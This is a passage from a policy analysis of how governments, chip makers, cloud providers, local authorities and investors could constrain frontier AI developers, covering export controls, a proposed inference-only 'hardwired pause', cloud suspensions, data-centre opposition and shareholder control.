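Governments have been much more willing than suppliers to use this leverage. The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower versions, the A800 and H800, and a year later the US restricted those too.

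The controls fit Farrell and Newman's conditions well. Nvidia is American, and export law lets the Commerce Department stop its sales. The department also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, including TSMC's chips. The US has less control over ASML and has needed the Dutch government's cooperation.

US policy on chip sales to China has since changed several times. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China, then allowed them again. In January 2026 it agreed to consider applications to sell the much faster H200, subject to limits on quantity and a 25% payment to the US government. That rule still excluded Nvidia's newer chips. The Chinese government has at times told companies not to buy chips that the US allowed, so its own policy accounts for part of China's chip shortage.

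The controls were still in place in the autumn of 2026, and they seem to have held back China's computing power. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China as a whole has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Some of that gap would probably exist without the controls, because American companies have spent more. But DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the chip bans were his company's problem and that money never had been.

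US export controls did not stop DeepSeek from building a strong model. It trained V3 on about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the rules changed in late 2023. When a supplier refuses to sell more chips, developers in China, as elsewhere, can keep using the ones they have already installed.

Smuggling also weakens the controls, though its scale is uncertain. In 2025, researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The central estimate is more than OpenAI used to train Astra, but the smuggled chips were older and probably went to many different buyers.

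*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways of catching evasion of export controls that officials could introduce within about a year. These methods would check whether chips are still where the exporter said they would be, whether the buyer is genuine, or whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. Checks on location and buyers would make smuggling harder, while checks on use would matter most for a Chinese company that legally rents chips in another country.

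Chinese companies are looking for substitutes at home. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, but a US official estimated in 2025 that it could make no more than 200,000 that year. Without EUV machines, Chinese factories have to print the finest features in several passes on older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. Vipra and Myers West cite an estimate that training a large model on chips from older factories would cost at least 33 times as much. Huawei's chips are better than the ones in that comparison, so its disadvantage should be smaller. Fithian says China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs some parts from abroad.

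Huang argues that the controls have helped Chinese chip companies by removing their strongest competitor. In 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. He has an interest in selling there, but he is probably right that the controls give China a reason to develop its own chips. Farrell and Newman give an older example. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication.

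The US has used its control over chips to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, and some of the same chips go to OpenAI instead. This makes AI safer only if American developers use a longer lead to be more careful. President Trump has dismissed the warnings about AI and says the US must stay ahead of China, so his administration is unlikely to use that control against American developers.

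### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed using the chip supply chain to stop all frontier AI developers at once. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. The new chips would run models efficiently but be impractical for training them, and manufacturers could also restrict the chips to approved models.

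In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, the researchers Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that training a model well beyond Astra would be hard to hide, because it would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. A few governments can control the supply chain for these chips. The EUV machines used to make them are also hard to smuggle, since ASML ships each one in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. If the factories made only inference chips, the economy could keep most of the benefits of existing AI, and countries would have less reason to break an agreement to pause development.

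Existing training chips would still be a danger. Governments would have to find and register nearly all of them, check that nobody was using them for training, and retire them as inference-only chips became available. Fithian thinks a census is feasible because companies record such expensive equipment when they buy it and when they claim tax deductions. Small "scientific preserves" under international supervision could keep some training chips for declared research.

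Eichengreen and his colleagues think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They assume the US and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other is doing so. Fithian says imposing a pause on an unwilling superpower would be much harder, although controls could at least slow that country down.

A simple version of inference-only hardware already exists. The Toronto company Taalas sells a chip with one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built permanently into the silicon. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports the company's claim that the chip generates text 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, though nobody had published an independent test. Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by frontier standards, so a frontier model would need many such chips. Few developers would want these chips now because they replace their models so often, but a pause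 would remove that problem.

How long the pause could last is the weakest part of the case. Suppose training a model like Astra takes 100,000 of today's chips, and better methods reduce that number by a constant factor each year:

| Efficiency gain per year | Chips needed after 5 years | Chips needed after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2 times | 3,100 | 100 |
| 3 times | 400 | 2 |

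Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months, which is close to the rate in the table's bottom row. At that rate, a small company could secretly train a model like Astra well before the ten years were up. The table probably overstates the danger, because a ban on large training runs would make it harder to test new methods. Copying Astra also wouldn't advance the frontier, and going further would take more chips. But each year a secret programme would need to hide far fewer chips.

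Governments could respond by also restricting research on efficiency. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that restrictions on algorithmic progress may become necessary, depending on how capable AI already is. These would be much harder to enforce than restrictions on chips, because ideas don't have to be physically shipped.

Gan (2026) is more pessimistic in *Agreements Have a Clock* about how long an agreement could last. In Gan's model of two rival countries, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner and its rival has less time to respond. Monitoring eventually costs more than cooperation is worth. Under Gan's calibration, the agreement lasts about 25 months if both countries also do verified safety research, and about 32 months if monitoring costs half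 as much.

These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, including how much computing a cheat would have. The hardwired pause would reduce that amount if factories stopped making training chips and governments retired the old ones. But this would take years, and Fithian concedes that the verification tools are still in development. The agreement would be most fragile at the start, while millions of training chips were still in use and there was no proven way to monitor them all.

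Inference-only chips might also help with training. Developers now improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training favours whatever worked. Generating the attempts is inference, so a developer with a few hidden training chips could use its legal inference-only chips for this part. A chip with one model permanently built in would be much less useful for this than one that can run different models.

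Smaller companies have a commercial objection to any freeze. David Bellamy, whose institute in the United Arab Emirates develops open-source models about six months behind the best American ones, told WKAR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever had the strongest model when a freeze began would dominate the market. Eichengreen and his colleagues accept that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists and say that governments would have to regulate them. Building approved models into chips might make this worse, because customers would have to replace hardware to switch to another developer's model.

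The hardwired pause would also divide the chip industry. Nvidia would have to give up its most valuable products and compete to design new ones. TSMC could manufacture the inference-only chips, and it already makes the one Taalas sells. Memory companies might lose the most, because the Taalas chip needs no high-bandwidth memory.

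## Cloud providers, data centre sites and electricity

A cloud provider keeps its chips in its own buildings and can lock a customer out of them within minutes, whereas Nvidia can't take back a chip it has sold. The provider can also see how much computing each customer uses and set conditions on that use in the contract.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argues that the cloud is a more precise tool than export controls, because a provider can limit a customer's computing or end access at any stage. Once a government lets a chip leave the country, it loses control of how the buyer uses it.

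### What a provider can see

Cloud providers record which machines each customer uses, and for how long, so they can bill them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider could probably use these records to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much computing the work has taken.

A provider can't tell what data a customer's model is learning from, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, unless it looks at the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove these things without revealing anything else. For now, a provider could enforce a limit on the size of training runs much more easily than a requirement that the model be safe.

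### From proposals to law

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make cloud providers check who their largest customers are, as banks must. Providers would keep records on anyone who used more than a set amount of computing, report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and refuse service to some of them. Heim and colleagues also suggested that providers could verify that developers were following the rules, and cut off those that weren't. They wanted the same duties to apply to companies like Google that supply their own computing, since otherwise a developer could avoid them by owning its data centres.

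In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain transactions involving large AI models (Crowell, *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, 2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement in January 2025.

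California came closer to covering American developers. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train the most powerful models, and to be able to shut down everything those customers were running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law California passed the next year left those duties out.

Since then, US policy has focused on Chinese companies that rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department did not count cloud computing as an export, and the bill would let the department regulate remote access anyway. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. A weaker bill from June, described in *US Cloud Bill Targets China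 AI Loophole* (2026), would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily.

The Commerce Department acted without either bill by regulating the chips inside the data centre instead of the service. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed long ago, if it starts renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

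The rule's threshold is low, at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export law. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach it. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 chips with the same score.

Congress may soon go further. The AI Overwatch Act would permanently ban Chinese companies from using the most advanced chips remotely, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the act in the annual defence bill.

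The US has adopted a version of the customer checks that Egan and Heim wanted, but only to close gaps in export controls. They also wanted the checks to give the government more oversight of frontier AI development in general. The rules may slow Chinese developers, but they don't require Oracle to report OpenAI's training runs to anyone, or give Amazon a reason to ask whether Anthropic's next model is safe.

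### Who hosts OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer that Microsoft built for it, and for several years it used no other large provider. By early 2026 it had promised to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, a reported $300 billion with Oracle over about five years from 2027, and $138 billion with Amazon over eight years. It also had smaller deals with other providers, including the specialist CoreWeave.

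Anthropic has spread its work in a similar way across Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Its main contracts run into the 2030s, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to make some committed payments as late as 2045. In September, Reuters put its total commitments at $518 billion or more over a decade, based on an earlier, confidential prospectus. Reuters said that Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of this or would owe the money even if it didn't use the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

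These commitments make it harder for Anthropic to resist a provider's demands. Suppose Google imposed a condition that Anthropic disliked but that did not seriously breach their contract. Anthropic could move its work to Amazon, but it would still owe Google the minimum payments.

### What a second host changes

Suppose a developer earns $800 million a week and rents 200,000 chips, half to serve customers and half to train its next model. If one provider supplies all the chips and suspends the developer, both serving and training stop. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so replacing the chips could take a year. The developer would lose about $42 billion in revenue over that year, so it would probably agree within days to almost anything the provider demanded.

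If the developer instead splits both training and serving customers equally between two providers, and one suspends it, half its customers lose service. The developer stops training at the other provider and uses those chips to serve them. If the switch takes two weeks, the developer loses half its revenue for that time, or $800 million.

With a second provider, the developer can restore service to its customers in two weeks instead of a year. But it has no chips left for training, and replacing those would still take about a year. Having several hosts therefore protects a developer's income better than its research. A provider could still delay a frontier model's development, although most of the financial damage would come later, as it would in a strike by researchers.

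A developer could move a half-trained model quickly. Even if the model took up 50 terabytes, copying it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take little more than an hour. It would be harder to find 100,000 free chips that are connected closely enough to work on one model. Developers have begun to spread training across several buildings, but this needs very fast links between them. Switching to a different family of chips partway through the run would take even longer. A developer with plenty of money can still be short of computing. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, according to thezvi, yet it said customers still wanted more computing than it could provide.

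### Parler and Unit 8200

Cloud providers sometimes suspend customers. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon told the social network Parler that it would suspend Parler's account the following night because Parler couldn't keep calls for violence off its site. Parler sued, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

Parler was offline for about five weeks before it found a small host in Los Angeles, because other companies besides Amazon refused to work with it. Its chief executive had said it could move quickly because it didn't rely on Amazon's proprietary software. The delay depended less on technology than on whether rival providers would take its business.

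Microsoft acted against a more powerful customer in 2025. In August, The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it had not looked at the customer's content, and it relied instead on its own business records, which showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. This fits what Heim and colleagues thought a provider could learn without reading a customer's data, although Microsoft needed journalists to tell it what to look for.

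Microsoft's suspension disrupted the unit much less than Amazon's disrupted Parler. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. As with Google and Project Maven, Microsoft stopped taking part in the project, which probably continued without it.

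Cutting off OpenAI would be quite different from either case. Parler was a tiny customer by Amazon's standards, and Unit 8200's storage fees can't have contributed much to Microsoft's revenue. Both suspensions also followed a public scandal, so keeping the customer might have harmed the provider more than losing it.

A closer test came in February 2026, when the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had followed this literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power. All three decided that the order covered only defence work and kept selling Claude to everyone else. They are unlikely to drop Anthropic over their own safety concerns, given that they didn't when their largest government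 customer demanded it.

### Mutual dependence

The sums involved help explain this. In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of commercial business it had under contract but had not yet delivered. Oracle is even more exposed. Its reported deal with OpenAI is worth $60 billion a year, slightly more than its total revenue in the financial year ending May 2025, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centres.

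In terms of the worked bargain, Oracle would lose over $1 billion a week by suspending OpenAI once that contract was fully running, and it might also owe damages. A threat that expensive is hard to believe unless Oracle could quickly rent the chips to somebody else. It could probably rent out some of them while computing is scarce, but few companies could take over a contract of that size.

Providers have a more general reason not to slow AI development. Vipra and Myers West argue that the companies that have paid for huge data centres want AI development to keep requiring them. Limits on training runs would leave these expensive data centres less used.

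Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with the developers they host. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could restrict its access to computing or raise the price, according to NDTV Profit's *Hyperscalers Turn Rivals*. If one of them suspended a developer's service on safety grounds, the suspension could look like an attempt to weaken a rival, as could a refusal by Google to supply chips.

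*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* suggests treating parts of the AI industry more like utilities, with a duty to serve customers on equal terms. This would protect Anthropic from an unscrupulous host. It could also stop a provider from refusing a developer it honestly thought was dangerous, unless the law made an exception. A government that wanted to protect developers and still have dangerous ones refused would have to decide for itself when a provider may cut a developer off.

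A joint threat would be much stronger than one from a single provider. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all refused to host training runs above a certain size, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have an obvious alternative. But this would require four competitors to agree to withhold a service, and Google would have to apply the limit to its own training runs.

### Land and power

Cloud providers depend in turn on people who have no stake in AI. A data centre needs land, building permits and a connection to the electricity grid, and the people who grant them are accountable to local voters or utility regulators.

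| Who | What they can withhold | Effect on a data centre already running | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility or grid operator | A grid connection | Little, except in a power shortage | Generate its own power or build elsewhere |
| Local authority | Zoning and building permits | Little, unless it wants to expand | Build elsewhere, sue or offer concessions |
| Air-quality regulator | Permits for generators | Potentially large if it relies on them | Use the grid or move the generators |
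| Residents | Their support, at hearings and elections | Little | Offer money, or pay for grid upgrades |

These powers mostly apply before a data centre opens. In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals, which can delay new campuses but doesn't disconnect those already running, such as the one in Abilene where OpenAI trained Astra. Texas does have one power over running data centres, a 2025 law that requires large new users of electricity to be able to cut their consumption in a grid emergency. Such a cut could interrupt a training run for hours, but not for months.

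On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform how they connect large electricity users, IBTimes UK reports. The review is largely about who pays for new power lines, so it could make connections faster as easily as slower.

Developers cancelled at least 25 data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as the year before, according to Heatmap Pro, the research arm of an American climate news site. Together the projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, nearly as much as four campuses the size of Abilene. Heatmap also found that about 40% of projects that met sustained opposition were eventually cancelled.

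Another tracker, Data Center Watch, counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025 alone, but that total includes projects delayed by a few months as well as those that were cancelled.

Even the cancellations are hard to interpret. Heatmap was following about 770 planned data centres, so the 25 cancellations are about 3% of the total. Developers sometimes apply in several places but intend to build in only one, and they rarely admit why they gave up. Many of the cancelled projects would also have been unrelated to frontier AI. But these counts cover 2025, and opposition has probably grown since. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

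Frontier developers have usually found a way around the opposition. In September 2025, the board of Saline Township in Michigan voted against rezoning farmland for a data centre campus. The property developer sued, and the township, which had little money for legal fees, settled within weeks. The campus went ahead, with OpenAI and Oracle as its users. xAI ran gas turbines at its first data centre in Memphis before it had a permit for them. For its second one nearby, it put turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

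Others try to win goodwill. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, to help bring new power plants online and to use less electricity at times of peak demand. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic was still working out what to do about the capacity it leases in existing data centres, which makes up a large part of what it uses.

### Does this constrain the frontier?

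So far, opposition has mostly changed where developers build. A training run needs only one site with enough power, and the developer can choose any place where it is allowed to build. If each proposed site had a 40% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, a developer that tried five sites would have about a 1% chance of being blocked at all five.

The decisions aren't fully independent, because residents in one town learn from those in another and a state government can rule out many sites at once. The number of suitable sites also shrinks as training runs grow. Many places could supply the power Astra needed, but a run on 400,000 chips would need about four times as much. Generating that much on site wouldn't be quick, because the makers of large gas turbines have long waiting lists.

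Delays are therefore more likely to constrain developers than a permanent lack of sites. The wait for power helped end OpenAI and Oracle's planned expansion at Abilene. If every new site took a year longer, developers would have to train their next models on fewer chips than planned. But if only some sites were late, developers who had power on time would gain an advantage over the others.

A national moratorium on new data centres, which Senator Bernie Sanders called for in December 2025, would be much harder to avoid. Existing chips would keep running, and developers could still build abroad, as OpenAI is doing in Abu Dhabi. But they would need US permission to export the chips, which a government committed to a moratorium could refuse.

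Unlike chip makers and cloud providers, many residents want to stop a data centre, and they lose little by trying. But most object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use or the loss of farmland, so a developer can satisfy them by building the same data centre somewhere else.

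## Investors, lenders and boards

Investors could refuse to fund a developer. This would constrain it more directly than a town turning down a data centre, since the developer can then spend its money somewhere else. OpenAI needs a lot of funding because its adjusted operating loss was about $3.6 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026.

### The structural power of capital

Investors can influence decisions without meeting one another or threatening anyone. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued this about governments in "The Market as Prison" (1982). Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates it with a government that considers doubling the minimum wage overnight. Employers would cut jobs and investors would move money abroad, so politicians who foresee this never try it. A government can't compel people to invest, so it has to offer them inducements.

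The sociologist Fred Block's 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (republished in Jacobin) explains how investors constrain governments. Officials depend on a healthy economy, because a slump reduces tax revenue and public support for them. Private investment largely determines how healthy the economy is, so investors collectively have a veto over policy, even though each of them thinks only about profit. Block called the sum of their judgements "business confidence" and stressed that it doesn't measure whether a policy serves investors' long-term interests.

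Almost every investor would lose from an AI catastrophe, but someone deciding whether to buy shares this month mostly wants to know whether the price will rise.

Critics such as David Vogel, whom *The Structural Power of Business* discusses, thought Lindblom overstated the structural power of business. Culpepper (2017) notes in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* that businesses often lose political battles, which is hard to explain if they hold a veto. Culpepper (2016), in *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics*, instead describes governments and large companies as dependent on each other. Governments had to rescue the biggest banks after the financial crisis, but banks that earned most of their money in the US also needed the goodwill of American officials.

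A chief executive who must raise money next year is in much the same position as the officials Block describes. In July 2025, WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would probably seek investment from Gulf states. He warned that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give those investors some "soft power" over the company.

Investor pressure mostly favours speed. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion by the start of June (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files to go public*), and investors were presumably paying for fast growth. Analysts thought Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to list before Wall Street ran out of capital (Saini and Wang, 2026, *Anthropic moves toward IPO, stepping up race with OpenAI*). A developer that paused for six months might lose that capital to its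 rival.

Falling investor confidence can also slow a developer, for reasons unrelated to safety. When OpenAI cut its fundraising target in the autumn, it could expect to have less to spend on computing.

### Votes, new money and share sales

A shareholder who dislikes what a developer is doing can vote against it, refuse to invest more, or sell.

Votes and board seats confer formal authority, which is decisive for those who have enough of it and nearly useless for everyone else.

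Investors have structural leverage over a developer because they can refuse to fund its next round. Refusing can cost them little, since they can put the money into something else, whereas a cloud provider such as Oracle can't easily find another customer as large as OpenAI. But investors who expect AI shares to soar would give up that expected profit, and if one investor refuses, another can usually take its place.

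OpenAI's funding is concentrated among a few investors. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank committed about 90% of the money in the round that closed in March 2026. If all three had refused to invest, OpenAI would probably have needed many months to replace them.

Selling a developer's shares is mostly a signal, because another investor buys them and the developer has as much money as before. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake of about 8% in Anthropic in 2024, other investors paid roughly $1.3 billion for it. FTX was raising cash for its creditors, but a sale in protest would also have left Anthropic's cash unchanged. *The Impact of Impact Investing*, by the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, estimates that sales by socially conscious investors raise a company's cost of capital too little to change what it does.

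A large fall in the share price would hurt a developer more. If its shares fell by 20%, it would have to issue 25% more of them to raise the same amount, and its employees' shares would also be worth less.

### Who can outvote whom

At most frontier developers, outside shareholders can't win a vote that the founders oppose.

| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who can decide an ordinary shareholder vote |
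|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | No single shareholder has a majority of the shares |
| Anthropic | Mostly the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The seven founders, with 50.1% of the votes |
| Alphabet | Its shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, with just over half |
| Meta | Its shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders | Elon Musk, with a large majority |

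Page, Brin and Zuckerberg get their votes from super-voting shares, which carry ten votes each, compared with one for an ordinary voting share. Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta.

Before SpaceX listed, Musk held about 42% of its shares and nearly 80% of the votes, according to US regulatory filings. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that SpaceX raised $86 billion in its June listing at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. The shares sold amounted to about 5% of the company, too little to end Musk's voting majority.

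When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27%, though later funding rounds have presumably diluted both stakes. The Foundation's real power is a special right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Its safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general, who could have opposed the restructuring, obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns, when deciding questions of safety.

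On paper, the OpenAI Foundation's power to overrule the company on safety is the strongest safety power that any board in the industry holds. But at the time of the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so using that power would largely have meant overruling their own decisions. OpenAI's board also had full formal authority in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman, but he was reinstated after investors and staff turned against the board.

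Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, which should make it easier for them to accept a costly delay. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' agreement. If that is still true, it limits the trust's independence.

A large investment doesn't necessarily bring any votes. Court filings in early 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights and no board seat.

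Founder control keeps outside shareholders from forcing Zuckerberg to slow down or Anthropic's founders to hurry. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes make that promise easier to keep, but they would also protect the founders from shareholders if they broke it, leaving the trust as the main check.

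### Shareholder resolutions

Shareholders of listed companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority. The approximate results of some early votes on AI were:

| Company | Date | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | December 2023 | Report on AI and false information | 21% |
| Amazon | May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
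| Meta | May 2024 | Report on AI and false information | 17% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Report on AI and false information | 18% |
| Microsoft | December 2024 | Report on where its AI training data comes from | 36% |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet understate outside shareholders' support for the proposals. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the Meta proposal, it won about 43% of the remaining votes. By the same reasoning, the Alphabet proposal won more than a third. That would be substantial dissent for a first attempt, but even unanimous support from outside shareholders would not have passed either proposal.

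None of these shareholder proposals asked a company to slow down. The most popular was about training data, which exposes Microsoft to copyright and privacy claims, so many supporters may simply have wanted to protect their investment. Companies have since been able to keep proposals off the ballot more easily, because in November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, said it would stop ruling on most disputes that season over whether a company could exclude a proposal.

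### How long the money lasts

A developer that holds $30 billion and spends $3 billion a month more than it earns will run out of cash in ten months. If a funding round takes three months to arrange and the company never wants to have less than four months' cash, it has to start raising money by the end of the third month. From then on, a refusal by its main investors would be alarming.

Other sources of money change the deadline and also change who can make demands:

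| What the developer does | Time until it needs more money | Who gains leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 months | Investors in the next round |
| Raises $80 billion by listing | About 37 months | Hardly anyone, until the money runs low |
| Borrows $30 billion at 10% interest | About 18 months | Lenders |
| Gets $2 billion a month from a state fund | 30 months, if the payments continue | The state behind the fund |
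| Cuts its spending by $1.5 billion a month | 20 months | Nobody new |

The loan could give lenders leverage well before the 18 months end. Loan agreements often contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep meeting. If a covenant in this loan required the developer to hold at least $15 billion in cash, the developer would breach it after about 14 months, and the lenders could then demand new terms or immediate repayment.

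The state fund brings more risk than the table suggests. If it stopped paying after a year, the developer would have $18 billion left, which would last six months. A government could also stop for political reasons that an ordinary investor would not have. State funds already invest in frontier developers. GIC, which belongs to Singapore's government, joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May 2026.

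If investors refused to provide more money, AI development would slow because developers would have to cut spending, and research and training take up most of the computing bill at a company like Anthropic. Long cloud contracts make this spending harder to cut quickly, so a developer with those contracts is more vulnerable to its investors than one that rents by the month.

Anthropic became much less vulnerable to pressure from investors when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and sold shares worth $81.3 billion. Its shares closed up 17%, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, on a day when the wider market fell by more than 2%. Together with the private share sale and the money it already had, the listing left it with about $250 billion, enough to last about seven years if it lost $3 billion a month. Its computing commitments could make its losses much larger, but investors can't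 threaten it with a shortage of money any time soon.

Anthropic's reported losses are a poor guide to when it will need money. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) puts them at more than $80 billion for 2026. But *Anthropic targets mega-IPO before US Thanksgiving holiday* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that more than $34 billion of the almost $42 billion it lost in 2025 came from a change in the estimated value of its liabilities. Such a change uses no cash. The operating loss that year was just over $8 billion.

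The listing also spread the new shares widely. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of them for retail investors, meaning members of the public (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Those shareholders would find it very hard to act together, but they do gain information, because a listed company must publish audited accounts and can be sued if it misleads them. If Anthropic said a model was safe when it knew otherwise, and its shares fell after an accident, its shareholders would have grounds to sue.

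OpenAI is still private. By early October it had postponed its listing, and Sam Altman argued that going public then would be unwise. It has therefore kept raising money from a few large investors, who have more leverage over it than Anthropic's new shareholders have over Anthropic.

### What investors have asked for

Investors have set conditions on large investments in frontier developers, but no such investment is publicly known to have depended on safety tests or a limit on training. In OpenAI's funding round of October 2024, investors could demand their money back if the company didn't end its nonprofit's control over its structure within two years. In 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could halve the total if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. Part of the money Google has promised Anthropic depends on performance targets.

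These terms show that investors can constrain a developer when they want to. In OpenAI's case, however, investors had been pushing to loosen a constraint. The company did restructure, and the Foundation kept its right to appoint directors only after two attorneys general became involved.

Microsoft had an even better opportunity to constrain OpenAI. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, Microsoft could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. In the deal that followed, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, and Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology into the 2030s. Microsoft was also entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. This share pays Microsoft for every extra sale, even one that is unprofitable for OpenAI, so Microsoft has a particularly strong reason to want OpenAI to grow.

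Several of the biggest investors are also suppliers. The US Federal Trade Commission studied three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, in some cases a share of their revenue, and rights to be consulted or to limit the developers' dealings with competitors. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch providers and could give the investors sensitive information, but did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

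Shishene Jing, who worked on the investigation, later argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that the arrangements effectively tied capital to cloud purchases. Smaller cloud companies couldn't compete for the developers' business because they didn't have comparable sums to invest. She added that OpenAI had once threatened to bring a competition complaint over the spending requirements.

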